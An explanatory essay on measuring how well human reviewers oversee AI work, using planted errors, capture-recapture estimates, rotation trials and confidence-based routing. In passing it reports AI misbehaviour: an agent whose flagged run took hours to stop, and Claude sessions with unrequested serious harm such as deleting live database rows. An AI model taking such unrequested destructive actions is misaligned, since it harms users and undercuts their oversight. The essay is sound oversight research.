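Like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, a low override rate can mean a good AI or inattentive reviewers. It becomes more useful once the organisation knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 5% of drafts are wrong, and reviewers override 2% of drafts. They then catch at most

2 ÷ 5 = 40%

of the errors, and fewer if some of the drafts they overrode were correct. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes rules for supervising AI in software security, recommends this comparison and concludes that someone who never overrides an AI known to make mistakes isn't reviewing.

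Few flags can mean few errors, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that customers may also stay silent because they don't know how to complain or fear the consequences. An insurer could test whether its letters make complaining hard by sending a randomly chosen half of its customers a letter with the complaint link at the top instead of the bottom. If the new letter brings in twice as many flags and staff uphold the same share of them, some justified complaints went unreported with the old letter.

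Meeting a deadline does not show that the decision was right, or even that the harm has stopped. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A team that measured only the time to first review would have missed that delay.

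Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic tests didn't reveal. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at four or five out of five. They spent almost 11 minutes on the programs they fixed and less than six on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

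Faster review isn't necessarily more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new way of displaying an AI's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that an organisation puts among the drafts to see whether reviewers notice it. For example, software could take a correct approval of a food-spoilage claim, change the district in the weather search and turn the draft into a denial. Once the reviewer has decided, the software shows her the original draft, so that no customer gets the planted answer. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, and a screener who spots a fake has to examine the bag again without it.

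Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 60 planted errors. Their catch rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 32%. The organisation can conclude that its reviewers miss most errors of this kind, but not that they have got worse since last quarter, when they caught 28%. If they caught 48 of 240, the rate would still be 20%, but the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

Judging one reviewer reliably takes many planted errors. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Each screener had to see about 100 images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck, provided the images weren't too easy. That level is enough for comparing groups. For scores with consequences,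 such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 images on average. A claims reviewer who saw two planted errors a week would need about two years to see that many, so a department can measure its team's performance long before it can fairly rank individual reviewers.

The test should also include drafts known to be correct, because planted errors alone can't reveal false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also rarely changed their own ratings after noticing a problem. A claims department should therefore assess the decisions reviewers send to customers, not whether the reviewers had doubts.

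### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A manager could get almost any catch rate by choosing which errors to plant. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one billing task but only 8% of those in another. *EduPanel* similarly found that experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest.

Staff who invent errors to test a check can easily forget omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers, found that good test errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. An insurer could remove any mention of the electricity company's letter from the AI's summary. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI mistakes may not resemble human ones, so staff may also fail to imagine some of them.

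The best source of test errors is probably the AI's own past errors, taken from audits and upheld complaints and put into new files. Reviewers will probably still do better on these than on errors nobody has noticed, because somebody has already managed to find them. Reporting a separate catch rate for each type of error at least keeps a high rate for wrong amounts from hiding a low rate for misapplied exclusions.

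Airports can compare results from projected threat images with results from more realistic covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues found that screeners who caught more projected threats also did better across 1,184 covert tests, so the images do measure a relevant skill. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones. Earlier research they cite found that about a third of the projected images at one airport looked unrealistic.

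An insurer can do the equivalent by filing a complete claim for a made-up customer, which tests the AI, its summary and the reviewer together. If the claim is wrongly denied, the insurer can also test the flag queue by complaining as that customer and timing the answer.

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose planting errors to test the staff who review AI agents' activity inside the leading AI companies. They found no published test of this kind. They point to airports and to American clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples. They expect such tests to overstate everyday performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

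### The effect on staff

Planted errors affect the reviewing they are used to measure. Airports use projected threats partly for this reason, because real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise almost never find anything or get feedback. At the airport in the 2025 study, 2.9% of bags contained a projected threat. If the illustrative firm planted errors at that rate, the share of wrong drafts its reviewers see would rise from 1% to nearly 4%. Reviewers would probably catch more real errors as a result, but the firm couldn't assume this would last after it stopped planting errors.

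The extra alertness may fade quickly. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some programs failed visibly, which showed participants that the AI could be wrong. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional planted error won't keep a reviewer alert all day.

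Staff can also learn to recognise the test. Screeners' scores at the European airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill rather than familiarity with the images. They advise replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%. They also warn that a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system has confirmed that it contains no fake threat. A reviewer who has just caught a planted error could likewise assume that the rest of the draft is correct.

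Screeners at the airport knew the system was monitoring them. A claims department should also tell its reviewers that it tests them, because reviewers who discover a secret test may come to see every odd draft as a trap. The department could also use the early results to improve the review screen and training before penalising anyone for poor results.

### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

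An organisation can plant errors in drafts to measure how well reviewers catch known mistakes. To find unknown ones, auditors can independently recheck a random sample of real drafts. But auditors miss errors too, so their count isn't the total number of errors in the sample.

Biologists face the same problem when counting animals. In 1896, Petersen devised a method to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*). A researcher catches some fish, marks and releases them, then catches another batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. Software engineers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

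Suppose reviewers find 40 errors in a set of drafts. Auditors check the same drafts without seeing the reviewers' decisions and find 50 errors, ten of which the reviewers had also found. The reviewers therefore caught 10 of the auditors' 50, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all errors, the total is

40 ÷ 0.2 = 40 × 50 ÷ 10 = 200

Together the two groups found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different errors, so they both missed about 120.

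The auditors have to see the drafts that reviewers rejected as well as those they approved. If they see only the approved drafts, they can't find any of the 40 errors the reviewers caught, so there is no overlap to calculate from.

An overlap of ten also leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval for a catch rate of 10 out of 50 runs from about 11% to 33%, which puts the total anywhere from roughly 120 to 360. Chapman's formula, a common correction for small numbers, gives

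(41 × 51) ÷ 11 − 1 ≈ 189

but Webster and Kemp show that such estimates are often too small.

More data won't correct the estimate if reviewers and auditors miss the same hard errors. Suppose another 100 drafts are wrong because of facts that appear nowhere in the file. Neither group can find them, so the counts remain 40, 50 and 10, and the estimate is still 200 when the true total is 300. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) calls this kind of dependence the method's known failure, and notes that the estimate always relies on an assumption the data can't test. An organisation can reduce the problem by having auditors gather evidence from outside the file, such as by phoning the customer or looking up the weather.

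Auditors' mistakes can instead make the estimate too high. If ten of the 40 errors that only they reported were actually correct drafts, the estimate should be 40 × 40 ÷ 10 = 160, not 200.

The same audit can show what share of errors customers flag. In the example, auditors found 40 errors that reviewers had approved. If customers had complained about two of them, the flag rate would be 5%, with an interval of about 1% to 17%. Customers need time to complain, so auditors should check decisions from a few months ago and correct any errors they find. For account bans or urgent treatment, a few months is too long to leave an error in place, so the organisation should audit those decisions immediately and accept a less complete count of complaints.

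### How to test rotation

Most of the evidence for rotation comes from other kinds of work, so a large claims department could learn a lot by testing it on its own reviewers. It could randomly assign half of them to keep their usual type of claim for six months, and the other half to swap types every month. Within each type, software would hand out drafts at random, so that neither group got easier files. Both groups would see the same planted errors. Auditors who didn't know which group a reviewer was in would recheck a sample of real decisions from both groups.

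The department should choose its main measure in advance, such as the catch rate on planted errors. Otherwise it could look at ten measures and report whichever improved. It should also record false alarms and review time, and keep measuring long enough to cover the first weeks after a swap, when newcomers know least, and the later weeks, when the others may have become complacent.

The main obstacle is size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 30%, the department needs about 290 planted errors in each group, or around 15 each for 20 reviewers. But 15 errors shown to one person are less informative than 15 errors shown to 15 people, because a careful reviewer will tend to catch many of them and a careless one few. If *m* is the number of errors per reviewer and *r* is the correlation between one reviewer's results, the number needed grows by a factor of

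1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With 15 errors per reviewer and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.4. The department then needs about 700 errors and 47 reviewers per group. Smaller departments could pool their results, or accept that they can detect only a very large effect.

A successful trial would still have to show that rotation is worth the time it takes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes reporting the cost per error at which a change in working methods breaks even. Suppose rotation adds half a minute to each draft and prevents one wrong decision in every 500 drafts. The department then spends 250 minutes for each error it prevents, so rotation is worthwhile only if the average error does more than about four hours' worth of damage. Wrongful account bans could easily do that much, but errors over small refunds probably don't.

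### Which cases should people decide?

A department that finds a low catch rate may do better by giving people fewer drafts to check. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this idea on fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, helped by an AI's estimate of the probability. In the first stage, 1,501 participants judged 30 statements each. The researchers used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested these on another 2,000 people, each assigned 40 statements.

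| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best policy let the AI decide when it gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, and left the rest to people. This worked because people did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was uncertain. When the AI was confident, people overruled it too often, mainly because they had too much faith in their own information. Showing them the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases added almost nothing.

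The gains are small, and the participants were amateurs checking trivia. Better AI may also leave less for people to add. In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time. Sending people the 13.9% of statements where people had the advantage would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, assuming they responded to the new model's estimates as they had to the older model's.

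The policy depends on the AI being calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the statements it considers 90% likely to be true are true. The researchers could adjust the AI's estimates because they knew whether each of about 42,000 statements was true. An insurer has far fewer confirmed answers, and a new fault can suddenly make old adjustments useless. If the weather agent searches the wrong district and finds no storm, it may be 99% confident in the denial. The policy then sends the denial straight to the customer, and no reviewer sees any of the claims affected by this fault.

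Suppose the illustrative firm's AI is confident about 9,000 of its 10,000 daily drafts, and that 45 of those are wrong, as are 55 of the other 1,000. Reviewers who saw only the uncertain drafts would catch at most 55 of the 100 errors.

AI systems are often confidently wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested AI tools on legal cases and counted wrong answers given with a confidence of at least nine out of ten. ChatGPT gave such answers in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents for businesses, found that confidence only modestly predicted which verdicts were right. For one model, raising the required reliability twice increased the share of cases needing human review from 0.8% to 22.4% and then to 37.9%.

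A firm that lets an AI decide cases when it is confident needs people to check a random sample of those decisions. If 300 sampled decisions all turn out to be correct, the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are wrong, though at 9,000 decisions a day, 1% would still mean 90 errors a day. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, shows the value of also reviewing cases the AI doesn't flag. When the simulated AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, compared with 25 when they also reviewed others.

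### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic has published a comparison of manual and automated command approval in everyday use of Claude Code. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety software had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm Claude did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Where users approved commands by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. Where an automated check approved them, 2.4% did. The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

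This agrees with Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The grading model could also have made mistakes, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

Looking only at flagged sessions could create a gap in harm rates between the two modes even if they are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of them with serious harm. If the safety software flags 160 manual sessions and 400 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions is 6.3% (10 of 160) for manual and 2.5% (10 of 400) for automated. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. It could settle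 the question by randomly assigning willing users to a mode and having people grade a random sample of all their sessions.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, though its experiment didn't test whether people catch more errors in such changes than in routine commands.
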